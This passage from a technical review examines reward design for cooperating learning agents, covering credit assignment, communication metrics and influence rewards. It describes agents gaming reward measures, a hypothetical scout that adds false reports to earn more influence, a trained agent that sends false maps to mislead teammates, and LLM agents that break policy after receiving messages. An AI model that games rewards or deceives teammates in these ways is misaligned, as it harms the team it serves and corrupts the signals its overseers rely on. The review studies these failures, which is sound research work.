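Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, repair the built-in reward by rewriting the reward code. To help the model find the fault, they built a diagnostic tool that replays a recorded moment of the game twice. In one replay, an agent interacts with the object in front of it while its partner stays still. In the other, both stay still. The difference in the agent's reward shows whether the bonuses favour the action. The difference was +5 for picking up an invalid soup. It was zero for starting to cook an incomplete one, so nothing discouraged that mistake.

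The model then produced two revisions in each of two rounds. The returns below come from one training run per version.

| Version | Reward difference for starting an invalid soup | Reward difference for picking one up | Team return | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalise invalid events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: add shared credit for placing ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
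| Round 2: make the pickup difference negative | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Round 2: also credit the supplier for a valid pickup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

The first revision penalised both invalid events, and the agents stopped making invalid soups but didn't make any valid ones either. The penalties had removed the reward for invalid soups without giving the supplier any reason to hand over more onions.

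The next version shared the credit for useful ingredient placements and slightly penalized holding a dish too early. The return rose to 110.7, even though picking up an invalid soup still earned a tiny positive reward. In the second round, the model made that reward slightly negative and, in one version, also rewarded the supplier when the cook collected a valid soup. Urgun and Gungor selected that version because it had the highest return.

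The diagnostic tool was only partly responsible for this repair. In Overcooked, it exposed the recipe fault by measuring which recipe actions the reward favoured, but it did not measure how the reward divided credit between the agents. The language model had to find a better division from other evidence, such as the code and the records of earlier runs.

Urgun and Gungor then repeated the credit test on the repaired reward. Each useful placement earned the pair 6, of which 4.5 went to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. Giving all 6 to the cook reduced the return by 67.7, to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The supplier still received its half of the delivery reward and its credit for valid pickups, but these rewards came too late to replace the 1.5 it had lost.

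### How much the repair improved the result

For the final comparison, Urgun and Gungor trained new agents five times with each reward, using random seeds that were not used in the search. One competing method was modeled on Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes a reward and revises it based on training statistics. Another was the same language-model agent without the diagnostic tool or the instructions to look for incentive failures.

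| Reward design | Mean return | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the repaired reward's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired with the diagnostic tool | 87.2 | 27.4 | |
| Manual reward | 65.6 | 32.7 | −8.8 to 50.3 |
| Eureka pattern | 65.1 | 15.4 | 2.5 to 41.7 |
| Agent without the diagnostic tool | 37.3 | 36.2 | 5.9 to 93.9 |

The repaired reward had the highest average, but with five runs the data do not rule out that simply sharing the built-in bonuses works as well. The repaired reward's score also fell from 128.7 during the search to 87.2 on the new seeds. Some fall is expected when a designer picks the best of several noisy results, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

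The repaired reward's lead narrowed with twice as much training. It reached 168.0, compared with 163.1 for the Eureka pattern and 101.9 for the agent without the diagnostic tool, which earned almost nothing in two of its five runs. All three intervals for the repaired reward's lead, including its lead over the manual reward, now contained zero. The Eureka search had also started from the manual reward, which already shared credit, while both agents started from the faulty built-in version. The evidence that credit allocation affects the return is much stronger than the evidence for this method of repair, because moving the credit to the acting agent lowered the return in every run.

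A related fault appeared in Level-Based Foraging, a game in which two agents have to collect each piece of food together. A hand-written reward gave each agent credit for approaching its nearest food, even when this took the pair further from any food they could reach together. The repaired reward slightly penalised such moves and gave more credit for progress towards a common target. It achieved a normalised return of 0.882, compared with 0.664 for the hand-written reward.

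### Difference rewards

Sharing every bonus equally was a reasonable guess in a kitchen with two essential workers, but it would also reward an agent that did nothing. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, proposed paying each agent according to the difference it makes to the team. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write this difference reward as

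Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where G(z) is the team's result and G(z₋ᵢ) is the result without agent i's contribution. Nothing that agent i does can change the second term. Any action that raises Dᵢ therefore raises the team's result by the same amount, provided the others' choices stay fixed. Paying every agent the full team result has this property too, but the subtraction removes much of the noise that comes from the other agents' actions.

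Agents can make the team's result worse even when their private rewards add up to that result. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this with six drivers who each choose the route that costs them least. Each trip costs 83 before a new road opens and 92 afterwards, because the drivers crowd onto overlapping routes. The total is always the sum of the private costs, but each driver ignores the cost they impose on the others.

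In the kitchen, a correct soup is worth 20 to the team and requires both agents, so the supplier and the cook each have a difference reward of 20. These rewards total 40 because each measures one agent's effect rather than a share of a fixed sum. A one-onion soup earns both agents nothing. Calculating difference rewards from deliveries alone corrects both the recipe fault and the credit fault.

The calculation has to include delayed effects, since an onion placed on the counter affects the team's result only later. Wolpert and Tumer handle this by setting to zero every later state that the agent's action affects. This doesn't require simulating what the other agents would have done instead, and their proof of alignment still holds.

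Difference rewards do not help agents start cooperating. If the supplier passes an onion and the cook ignores it, the team earns nothing with or without the supplier, so the supplier's difference reward is zero. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer describe this difficulty in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, for tasks where several robots must act together. An earlier method, D++, rewards an agent for what it could have achieved with imaginary partners. But these partners are copies of the agent itself, and a second supplier would not help the first make soup. Dixit and colleagues therefore let each agent learn which type of partner to imagine, which worked over 40 per cent better than choosing at random. This gives the supplier a reason to offer onions before the cook has learned to use them, but it also rewards help that the real team may never use.

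Any fault in G also carries over to the difference reward. Suppose the designer includes the built-in bonuses in G. A one-onion soup then earns the pair 3 for the onion, 3 for the dish and 5 for the pickup, and removing either agent would reduce this total to zero. Each agent would therefore receive a difference reward of 11, which correctly measures its contribution to G even though the soup is worthless.

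The calculation can also be difficult. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) explain in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that it usually requires a simulator or an estimate of the reward function, and that the designer has to choose a default action to replace the agent's own. Their method, COMA, instead trains a central network to estimate the value of joint actions. COMA compares the estimated value of the agent's action with the average value of the actions its policy might have chosen, while holding its teammates' actions fixed.

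Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping to give agents earlier guidance. In a simulation where 100 agents chose sections of a beach, they learned up to 23.8 times faster with the combination than with difference rewards alone. The designer had to write a potential by hand that favoured a suitable section for each agent, which required already knowing roughly what a good solution looked like.

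The subtraction is even harder for teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) considers a Thinker that proposes reasoning and a Solver that writes the final answer. The Solver can produce an answer without the Thinker, and a program can score it, but without the Solver there is no answer to score. A training method can also assign credit to individual messages by removing or replacing each one and estimating how the result changes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys training methods and lists only one that does this explicitly. The computation required grows with both the length of the exchange and the number of messages.

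## Messages that carry information nobody uses

Giving an agent credit for a message makes sense only if the message had an effect. Designers often look for signs of an effect by checking whether messages carry information about what the speaker sees or does. In 2019, Lowe and colleagues showed that this check can be misleading. They trained agents whose messages predicted the agents' own next actions, but agents that received random symbols instead of those messages did just as well. This was a flaw in the measure rather than reward gaming, since the messages had not been rewarded, but a reward based on such a measure would have the same flaw.

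### A matrix game with a free message channel

Lowe and colleagues used matrix games, in which each agent had a table giving its payoff for every pair of actions. In each round, both agents saw both tables. One agent sent a symbol, the other saw it and replied with a symbol, and then both acted at once. Sending messages did not reduce payoffs, and neither agent remembered earlier rounds. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with four, six or ten symbols respectively, enough to name every action. The agents' payoffs only partly agreed, so they were not a team with a shared reward, but each could still gain from knowing what the other was about to do.

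When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents adapted to each other's habits, usually by settling on one action each, and did not learn to communicate. The researchers therefore drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made the other agent harder to predict and should have made its messages more valuable.

### Three measures of communication

The main measure in the study was speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between a speaker's message m and its own next action a:

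SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages, and the probabilities are frequencies over many rounds. The result is zero if the message carries no information about the action. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used an earlier, normalised version that also gives a lower score to a speaker who uses several symbols for the same action.

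Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula but replaces the speaker's action with the listener's. Causal influence, which Lowe and colleagues proposed as a more direct measure of listening, requires an intervention. The experimenter holds the listener's observation o fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn, and records how the listener's action probabilities change:

CI = Σ p(m) Σ p(a | o, m) log [p(a | o, m) / p(a | o)]

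The inner sum is the KL divergence between the listener's action probabilities after message m and its average probabilities across all the messages.

A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. A lamp lights up on the left or the right with equal probability. The speaker names the lit side and then goes there. Each of the two matching pairs of message and action has probability 1/2, while p(a)p(m) is 1/4, so with logarithms to base 2

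SC = ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit

This is the highest possible score with two actions, and it doesn't depend on the listener at all.

| Listener | Speaker consistency | Instantaneous coordination | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Sees the lamp, follows it and ignores the message | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Cannot see the lamp and goes where the message points | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
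| Cannot see the lamp, and has to match the speaker in half the rounds and do the opposite in the rest | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The last listener depends on every message, but its responses cancel out when averaged over rounds. Lowe and colleagues gave a similar example to show that instantaneous coordination can miss real listening. In the second row, the lamp can guide both agents, so a positive score isn't sufficient evidence of listening, although Lowe and colleagues regarded it as such.

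The causal influence column weights the two messages equally, whereas Lowe and colleagues' algorithm weights them by the speaker's probability of sending each one. Under the algorithm's weighting, a speaker that always sends the same message in a given situation would score zero even if the listener obeyed it, because there would be no second message to compare.

### Scrambling the messages

With random payoffs, the agents appeared to communicate. Plots of their policies showed one agent clearly signalling its next action. Speaker consistency was between 0.19 and 0.54, compared with at most 0.016 for random messages. These values use natural logarithms, so the maximum with two actions is 0.693.

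But the messages had almost no causal influence. The published scores cannot fall below the logarithm of the number of symbols. In the smallest game, this minimum is 1.386, and the average score was 1.408. Scores were within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89.3 per cent of games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of games with eight.

The researchers then trained new agents with scrambled messages, replacing each message with a random symbol before it arrived, so that no message could affect either agent's behaviour or learning. Speaker consistency, measured on the messages the agents tried to send, was about the same as without scrambling. Rewards were also similar, at 1.42 with scrambling and 1.43 without in the smallest game, and 1.13 with and 1.12 without in the largest.

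| Speaker consistency | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows report tests of the researchers' explanation. Each agent had one network with shared layers and separate outputs for its action and its message. To choose good actions, the agent needed the shared layers to separate situations that called for different actions. The message output used the same layers, so its symbols tended to follow the same divisions. Speaker consistency was high even when the message output was left at its random starting values. Giving messages a separate network removed most of this consistency, though not quite all of it in the game with four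 actions.

The agents also had little reason to listen. Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict an agent's action and found that they did about as well without the agent's message. Both agents could see both payoff tables, which already contained most of what the message revealed. The result is therefore weaker evidence about teams whose members see different things, where a message can supply something new. Lowe and colleagues expect this failure could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design, but they don't claim that the failure itself is common. They found the same pattern with a different learning algorithm and agents that remembered the previous five rounds.

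### Paying a speaker to be consistent

With a reward for speaker consistency, these agents would have gained reward for a pattern that their networks produced by accident. They would also have had no incentive to make the messages useful, because its formula doesn't include the listener.

Such a reward can even make the speaker act worse. Speaker consistency can never exceed the entropy of the speaker's actions, so a speaker that always takes the same action scores zero, however clearly it announces it. Suppose going left is worth 1 to the team and going right is worth nothing. The best speaker always goes left. If the designer adds β times speaker consistency, and the speaker goes right with probability p and always announces its choice, its expected total is

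1 − p + βH(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of its choice in bits. The total is highest at p = 1/(1 + 2^(1/β)). With β = 1, the speaker goes right a third of the time, and the team return falls from 1 to 0.67. With β = 0.2, it goes right about 3 per cent of the time. The speaker varies its behaviour only to have something to announce.

This calculation follows from the formula. Lowe and colleagues did not train agents on speaker consistency, but warned that measures of communication may be exploitable and recommended using several together.

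### Bonuses for signalling and listening

Eccles and colleagues did turn measures of this kind into training targets. Their signalling bonus pays for messages that depend on the speaker's whole history, not on its next action, so it doesn't pay the speaker to vary its actions in the same way. In their first version, the bonus was simply the mutual information H(m) − H(m given x), but this led to poor solutions, probably because the training signal becomes infinitely steep as the speaker approaches the optimum. They used instead

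signalling bonus = λH(m) − (H(m given x) − target)²

The first term, weighted by λ, rewards the speaker for using all symbols equally often overall. The second keeps the speaker's randomness in any given situation close to a target, typically half the maximum entropy.

The listening bonus compares the listener's action probabilities with an estimate of what they would be without the messages:

listening bonus = Σ |p(a given history and messages) − p(a given history alone)|

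The sum runs over the listener's actions. This bonus goes to the listener for reacting to messages, whereas the influence rewards in other work go to the speaker for causing a reaction.

Both bonuses worked well in the digit task, where the listener must add the speaker's digit to its own. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents in each condition and counted a run as good if its average reward exceeded 0.2, twice what agents can earn by ignoring the channel.

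They also tested a longer game called Treasure Hunt. One agent can find the treasure but never reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search four tunnels. They counted a run as good if its reward was above 13, the highest reward in 50 runs without communication.

| Bonus | Good runs, digit task | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Mean reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
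| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

A bonus for the speaker's influence on the listener, which they also tried, did not significantly improve the result in either task.

Measurements during training support their explanation of why the other bonuses helped. In the digit task, they calculated how much an ideal listener could gain from the speaker's current messages, and how much an ideal speaker could gain from the current listener. The signalling bonus raised the listener's potential gain first, and the listening bonus raised the speaker's first, so each bonus gave the agent that didn't receive it something to learn from.

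Another test, in Treasure Hunt, examined whether the collector was using the messages. When the channel was overridden with the symbol most strongly associated with one tunnel, the collector in a typical trained pair reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101. But the finder in this pair had learned to report on only one of the four tunnels, so the collector had to search the others itself. Agents without the bonuses often settled on similarly limited protocols, so the bonuses probably did not cause the limitation, but they did not prevent it either.

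### Useless behaviour that would earn the bonuses

Under the signalling bonus, a speaker in the digit task could report the slant of the handwriting instead of the digit and earn the same bonus. In Treasure Hunt, a speaker could step through its five symbols in a fixed order as time passes, with enough randomness to meet the target. The collector would learn nothing about the treasure, even though the speaker would use every symbol equally often and its messages would depend on its history, which shows how much time has passed.

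Suppose a listener receives "left" or "right" equally often. If it always obeys, its action probabilities are 1 and 0, compared with ½ and ½ on average, so its listening bonus is ½ + ½ = 1. A listener that always does the opposite also earns 1. Combining the two bonuses doesn't solve the problem, since a finder that acts as a clock and a collector that chooses tunnels by the clock would both earn their bonuses.

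Eccles and colleagues did not report any of these policies. One likely reason is that useful and useless messages earned about the same bonuses, but only useful messages also raised the team return. Unlike in the scout example, sending messages in these tasks did not lower the agents' reward, so they could communicate well and still earn most of the bonus.

The signalling bonus can still conflict with the task. With 20 symbols and the typical target, a speaker that maximises the bonus conveys only half of log₂ 20, or about 2.2 bits, but identifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If Eccles and colleagues used that target here, the speaker had to give up some of the bonus to distinguish all ten digits. Good runs with the signalling bonus alone averaged a reward of 0.99, so the team return evidently outweighed the bonus.

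### Testing a message by replacing it

The early problems with measurement persist. A survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), reports recurring mismatches between what researchers want to measure and the metrics they use. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) redefines speaker consistency as the similarity of messages about the same type of event. By this definition alone, a speaker that sent the same message about everything would get a perfect score.

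Removing messages after training is also an unreliable way to test whether agents use them. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) set every message to zero and saw the success rate fall from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent, which it interprets as confirmation that the agents actively used their messages. Even if so small a drop is real, it may have occurred simply because the network had never seen an input of all zeros, a problem Lowe and colleagues had warned about. They recommended measuring a channel's value by training agents from scratch with and without it.

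Retraining is rarely practical for large language models, so recent studies instead replace a message with a similar one. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied this method to models that send each other internal numerical representations instead of text. They compared results when the receiver got the real message, no message, or a message the same sender had produced for a different problem. If the message from the other problem helps as much as the real one, the receiver isn't benefiting from what the sender worked out about the current problem.

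| Model and test | Total effect of the message on accuracy | Effect of a message about another problem | Added effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.00 points | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

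In the first row, the channel had almost no net effect because the messages' useful content offset the harm of receiving any message at all. In the last row, most of the improvement remained even when the message was about the wrong problem. Each test used only 40 to 100 problems, and several of the smaller effects could be zero. Zhang and Emu also measured how much messages changed the receiver's predictions, and found that large changes did not reliably go with better answers.

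A receiver may also fail to use a good message because the message is hard to process. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, had one agent send a compressed table of 1,024 entries to a model that needed one of them. The model answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had eight times as much room to reason. A low listening score therefore doesn't prove that the message was useless.

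A high score also doesn't prove that listening helped. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) gave language-model agents tasks in which they could break a policy, and compared their behaviour when a teammate's message was delivered, hidden or replaced with a neutral placebo. Where the acting agent already had a safe option, it broke the policy in 21.4 per cent of cases with the real message, 5.0 per cent with the placebo and 1.0 per cent with no message. In other tasks, only the message contained the information needed to act safely, and delivering it raised safe completion by 74.2 percentage points. Zhu built the tasks to produce these opposite situations, so the figures don't show how often either occurs in practice.

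When agents' interests conflict, one may use a message at the other's expense. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) trained receivers that used a message to find their own best action but left the sender worse off than if it had sent nothing. This counts as successful communication when measured by causal influence alone, so they proposed also requiring that both agents benefit. In a team with a shared reward, this means checking that the team return rises.

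Language-model teams can also change their behaviour in response to messages without getting better results. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of coding agents, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, add separate features to the same software. The agents used up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly improve their success rate. They often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. The researchers reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 42 per cent to agents that ignored a partner's clearly stated plan. *Silo-Bench* (2026) similarly found, in 1,620 experiments, that agents actively exchanged information but failed to combine what they had gathered.

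Replacing messages gives much better evidence than speaker consistency, but it takes far more computation. Zhang and Emu ran the receiver seven times for each attempt at a problem: once with the real message, once with none, once with a message the receiver had generated itself, and four times with messages about other problems. Rewarding messages on this basis would require repeating such comparisons throughout training, whereas measuring speaker consistency takes only a record of what the speaker said and did.

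## Rewarding a message for changing what a teammate does

A speaker rewarded for consistent signals can earn that reward even if nobody listens. A designer might instead reward a speaker only when its message changes the listener's behaviour. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues did this in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that a speaker cannot earn this reward with messages that don't help the listener, because the listener will ignore them. This argument holds for some listeners but fails for others that designers are likely to use.

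### The influence reward

The influence reward is the causal influence that Lowe and colleagues used to measure listening, calculated for one message at a time. For a scout and a collector, it is the KL divergence between the collector's action probabilities after the actual message m and the average of what they would have been after each message the scout might have sent:

influence reward = Σ p(a | o, m) log [p(a | o, m) / p(a | o)]

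The sum runs over the collector's actions, and a speaker with several listeners receives the total for all of them. Suppose the collector would choose either of two sites with a probability of 0.5, and the message "left" raises the probability of going left to 0.9. The scout then earns

0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

It earns the same 0.53 bits if the prize is on the right.

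The reward, averaged over all messages, equals the mutual information between the message and the listener's action. This is because p(a, m) = p(m)p(a | m), so p(m) cancels inside the logarithm in the mutual information. Jaques and colleagues rewarded each message separately so that a speaker could more easily learn which messages had an effect.

An individual message earns the most reward when it makes the listener do something unusual. If the collector goes left in 90 per cent of rounds, a message that sends it right earns log₂ (1 / 0.1), or 3.3 bits, while a message that sends it left earns only 0.15 bits.

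### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games with five agents each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply. Each agent earns 1 for every apple it collects, and can pay 1 to fine another agent 50. These agents don't share a reward, but the researchers used the group's total to judge how well they cooperated. Each influence-seeking agent learned from

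α × its own task reward + β × its influence reward

The first experiment rewarded influence through actions. One agent in Cleanup learned to stand still unless it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. In a separate test, an agent could release another from a box. It did so in 88 per cent of episodes with the influence reward and never without it. The formula would also have rewarded shutting the box, since that would change the other agent's behaviour. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways.

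The second experiment gave each agent a channel with up to nine symbols and a separate policy for choosing among them. Only this message policy received the influence reward. The policy that moved the agent around the game learned only from the agent's own task reward.

In the third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used these predictions to estimate its influence. It received the reward only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions about them were more accurate. Jaques and colleagues note that this might encourage agents to stay close together. They cite Guckelsberger and colleagues, whose video-game opponents sought influence over the player's future state and simply tended to stay near the player.

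| Training reward | Group's total in Cleanup | Group's total in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own task reward | 89 | 485 |
| Own task reward with a penalty for inequality (an earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Rewarding influential messages nearly doubled the group's total in both games, although the earlier method still did better in Cleanup. Part of the improvement could have come from the message channel itself, since the agents in the first row didn't have one. But agents with the influence reward also did better for most of training than agents that learned to use the channel from task reward alone.

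The group's total reward was an imperfect measure of cooperation. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, which raised the total because the other agents then had a more sustainable supply. The researchers excluded these runs.

In Cleanup, the best settings found in a random search had α = 0 for the message policy, so speakers learned what to say from influence alone. In Harvest, the best value was 1. The Cleanup speakers had no direct incentive to help anyone collect apples, but task reward still shaped the outcome because the listeners' movements depended on it and the researchers used the group's total reward to choose the settings. A designer who set α to zero without checking that total might get a different result.

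Agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more individual reward. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This could be because the messages were useful, or because successful training made agents both better at collecting apples and more responsive to messages.

### The argument from the free listener

An agent can influence another by standing in its way, which may be bad for both. Jaques and colleagues argue that messages are different:

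1. Nothing forces a listener to act on a message, so it is free to ignore one without useful information.
2. The policy that chooses the listener's actions learns only from task reward.
3. A listener will therefore change its action only if the message helps it earn more task reward.
4. A speaker can therefore earn influence rewards only by sending useful information.

The third step assumes that training has already removed every unhelpful response. It also assumes that the listener can recognise a helpful message, whereas a learning algorithm can only find which responses increase reward on average. Even if the conclusion is true and messages help the listener, the team benefits only if the listener's reward agrees with the team's.

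### A listener that is still learning

An untrained listener's actions vary somewhat with the symbols it receives, because the symbols enter its network together with its observations and the network starts with random weights. The speaker immediately receives influence reward for this variation, whether or not it is useful. Task reward should eventually weaken the harmful responses, but by then the speaker may have switched to another symbol that still has an effect.

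This failure is inferred from how the agents learn. Jaques and colleagues did not report it, and their agents' higher total rewards suggest that it was rare or temporary. The early rewards for influence could also help by giving a speaker a reason to use the channel before anyone understands it, but the influence bonus Eccles and colleagues tried made no significant difference.

Language models also have trouble ignoring messages, because their earlier training taught them to respond to the text they are given. Zhu's placebo tests showed how harmful this can be, even in agents with no influence reward.

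### A listener that cannot check what it hears

Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker that sent unreliable information would lose influence over time because their agents met repeatedly. They acknowledge that this might not hold if agents met only once. But repeated meetings don't guarantee honesty, because a listener that cannot check individual messages will keep following them as long as this works better on average than ignoring them.

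Suppose the prize is on the left in 90 per cent of rounds and the scout knows where it is. A collector that receives no messages always goes left. Now suppose the scout says "right" whenever the prize is on the right, but also says it falsely in 9 out of every 100 rounds.

| Scout's policy | Rounds in which it says "right" | Rounds in which the collector finds the prize | Influence per round |
|---|---|---|---|
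| Always says "left" | 0% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Tells the truth | 10% | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Adds false reports of "right" | 19% | 91% | 0.70 bits |

When the collector hears "right" from the dishonest scout, the prize is there 10 times out of 19. Going right is still slightly better than going left, so even a fully trained collector will keep following the message. The scout earns about 50 per cent more influence reward than it would by telling the truth, while the benefit of communication falls from 10 percentage points to 1.

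If the scout also receives the team's reward, with each prize worth 1, these lies increase its total when β is more than about 0.39 times α. With α = 0, the lost prizes do not reduce the scout's reward at all. Jaques and colleagues did not report such a strategy, and a learning agent might not find this balance. It might lie so often that the collector stops following its messages, and then have to become more truthful. But the example shows that a listener that is free to ignore messages and learns only from task reward can still follow messages that are almost worthless.

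Even a truthful speaker may report the wrong thing. Suppose the scout can make only one report per round, and can say either which of two paths is quicker or whether there is a trap. The two matters are independent. Each path is equally likely to be quicker, and choosing the quicker one is worth 0.05 to the team. A trap is present in 10 per cent of rounds and causes a loss of 1 unless the collector takes a detour, which causes a loss of 0.2.

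| Subject of the report | Gain in team return per round | Influence per round |
|---|---|---|
| The quicker path | 0.025 | 1 bit |
| The trap | 0.08 | 0.47 bits |

A scout rewarded only for influence would report the path, although the warning is worth more than three times as much. Both reports are true and help the collector. The influence reward depends on how much a report changes the collector's decision, regardless of how much that change is worth.

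### A speaker with interests of its own

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a speaker benefits at its listeners' expense. They first trained teams of simulated robots, which could send each other numerical messages, to maximise their combined reward. They then replaced one robot with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the others' policies stayed fixed. In two of the three tasks, robots earned rewards for being the first to visit a cell of the map. In the third, they had to reach assigned goals without getting in each other's way.

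| Task | Self-interested agent, unable to send | Self-interested agent, able to send | Average of the others, if it couldn't send | Average of the others, if it could | Average of the others after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the whole area (6 agents) | 45.5 | 103.7 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Explore one side (6 agents) | 27.6 | 90.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reach assigned goals (16 agents) | 17.8 | 37.7 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

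The self-interested agent more than doubled its reward in every task by sending messages. In the exploration tasks, the total reward for all the agents hardly changed, so the messages mostly transferred reward from the others to the sender. In the third task, the messages reduced the total from about 438 to about 171, calculated by multiplying the averages by the number of agents.

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct a robot's observations from the messages of cooperative agents. When they applied it to the self-interested agent's messages, the network produced false maps. The agent learned to mislead the others because they were competing for the same cells or space, even though it received no reward for lying or for harming them. In a version without this competition, sending messages made no difference to performance.

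The results after retraining support part of the free-listener argument. Once the other agents could learn again, they recovered most or all of their losses, and the self-interested agent ended up with less than it had earned without sending messages. Listeners can therefore protect themselves if they keep learning. But designers often stop training before deployment, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left for later work the case where both sides keep adapting.

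None of these agents received an influence reward, so the experiment shows that messages can influence listeners harmfully, but not that influence rewards cause such harm. Still, rewarding only the speaker for influence gives it an interest that the listener doesn't share.

The sender can also be the one that loses, as in experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues. In their game, the sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, with the receiver's always b degrees further round. Only the sender observes its target. The receiver chooses a point after seeing the sender's message, and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. Without communication, each agent's loss averages 90 degrees.

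When the sender used a fixed set of symbols, less information got through as b increased, and almost none did once b reached 120 degrees. But when the messages were continuous numbers, the receiver could often locate its own target even at 120 or 150 degrees. At 150 degrees, the receiver's loss was near zero and the sender's was near 150, much higher than if the sender had revealed nothing. Their combined loss was still lower than without communication, so this would have counted as a success by the group's total, as it would by causal influence.

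The message helped the listener, as Jaques and colleagues would expect, but only by hurting the sender. The listener exploited the sender much less when Noukhovitch and colleagues changed how the sender's network represented the spread of its messages, which suggests that the sender had not learned to hide the information. An influence bonus would give such a sender another reason to keep revealing it.

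### A language model that stopped contributing

In language-model teams, researchers have used an influence reward to solve the opposite problem, an agent whose messages have too little effect. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system that divides a mathematics problem between two agents. A planner decides what to do next and a reasoner carries it out, and they take turns until they have an answer. Both are the same language model with different instructions, so they have no conflicting interests.

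ReMA trains its agents with a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's score with the group average. Training makes the messages in an attempt more likely if it scores above the average (a positive advantage) and less likely if it scores below (a negative advantage). Since ReMA scores only the final answer, every turn in an attempt receives the same advantage.

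After this training, the reasoner often sent blank replies or repeated what the planner had said. In one example, the problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoner sent a blank reply, the planner ended the discussion, and the reasoner submitted 2,520 instead of the correct answer, 1,260.

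Zhang and colleagues confirmed the pattern by preventing the model from attending to a message and measuring how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect. During training with ReMA, the planner's influence grew and the reasoner's eventually fell almost to zero.

The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 afterwards. Instructing the reasoner to avoid empty replies and the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner raised the score to 75.6. Each of these differences is only a few problems. Across seven benchmarks, ReMA training raised the average score of a team based on a model with 7 billion parameters from 50.24 to 51.97 per cent, so the fall on MATH500 was not typical. However, a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 55.08 per cent on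 the same benchmarks.

### How averaging over turns puts a price on talk

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail in ReMA's training formula. To stop long exchanges from dominating training, the formula divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, T. Leaving out some technical terms, the strength with which training reinforces a turn is

advantage / T

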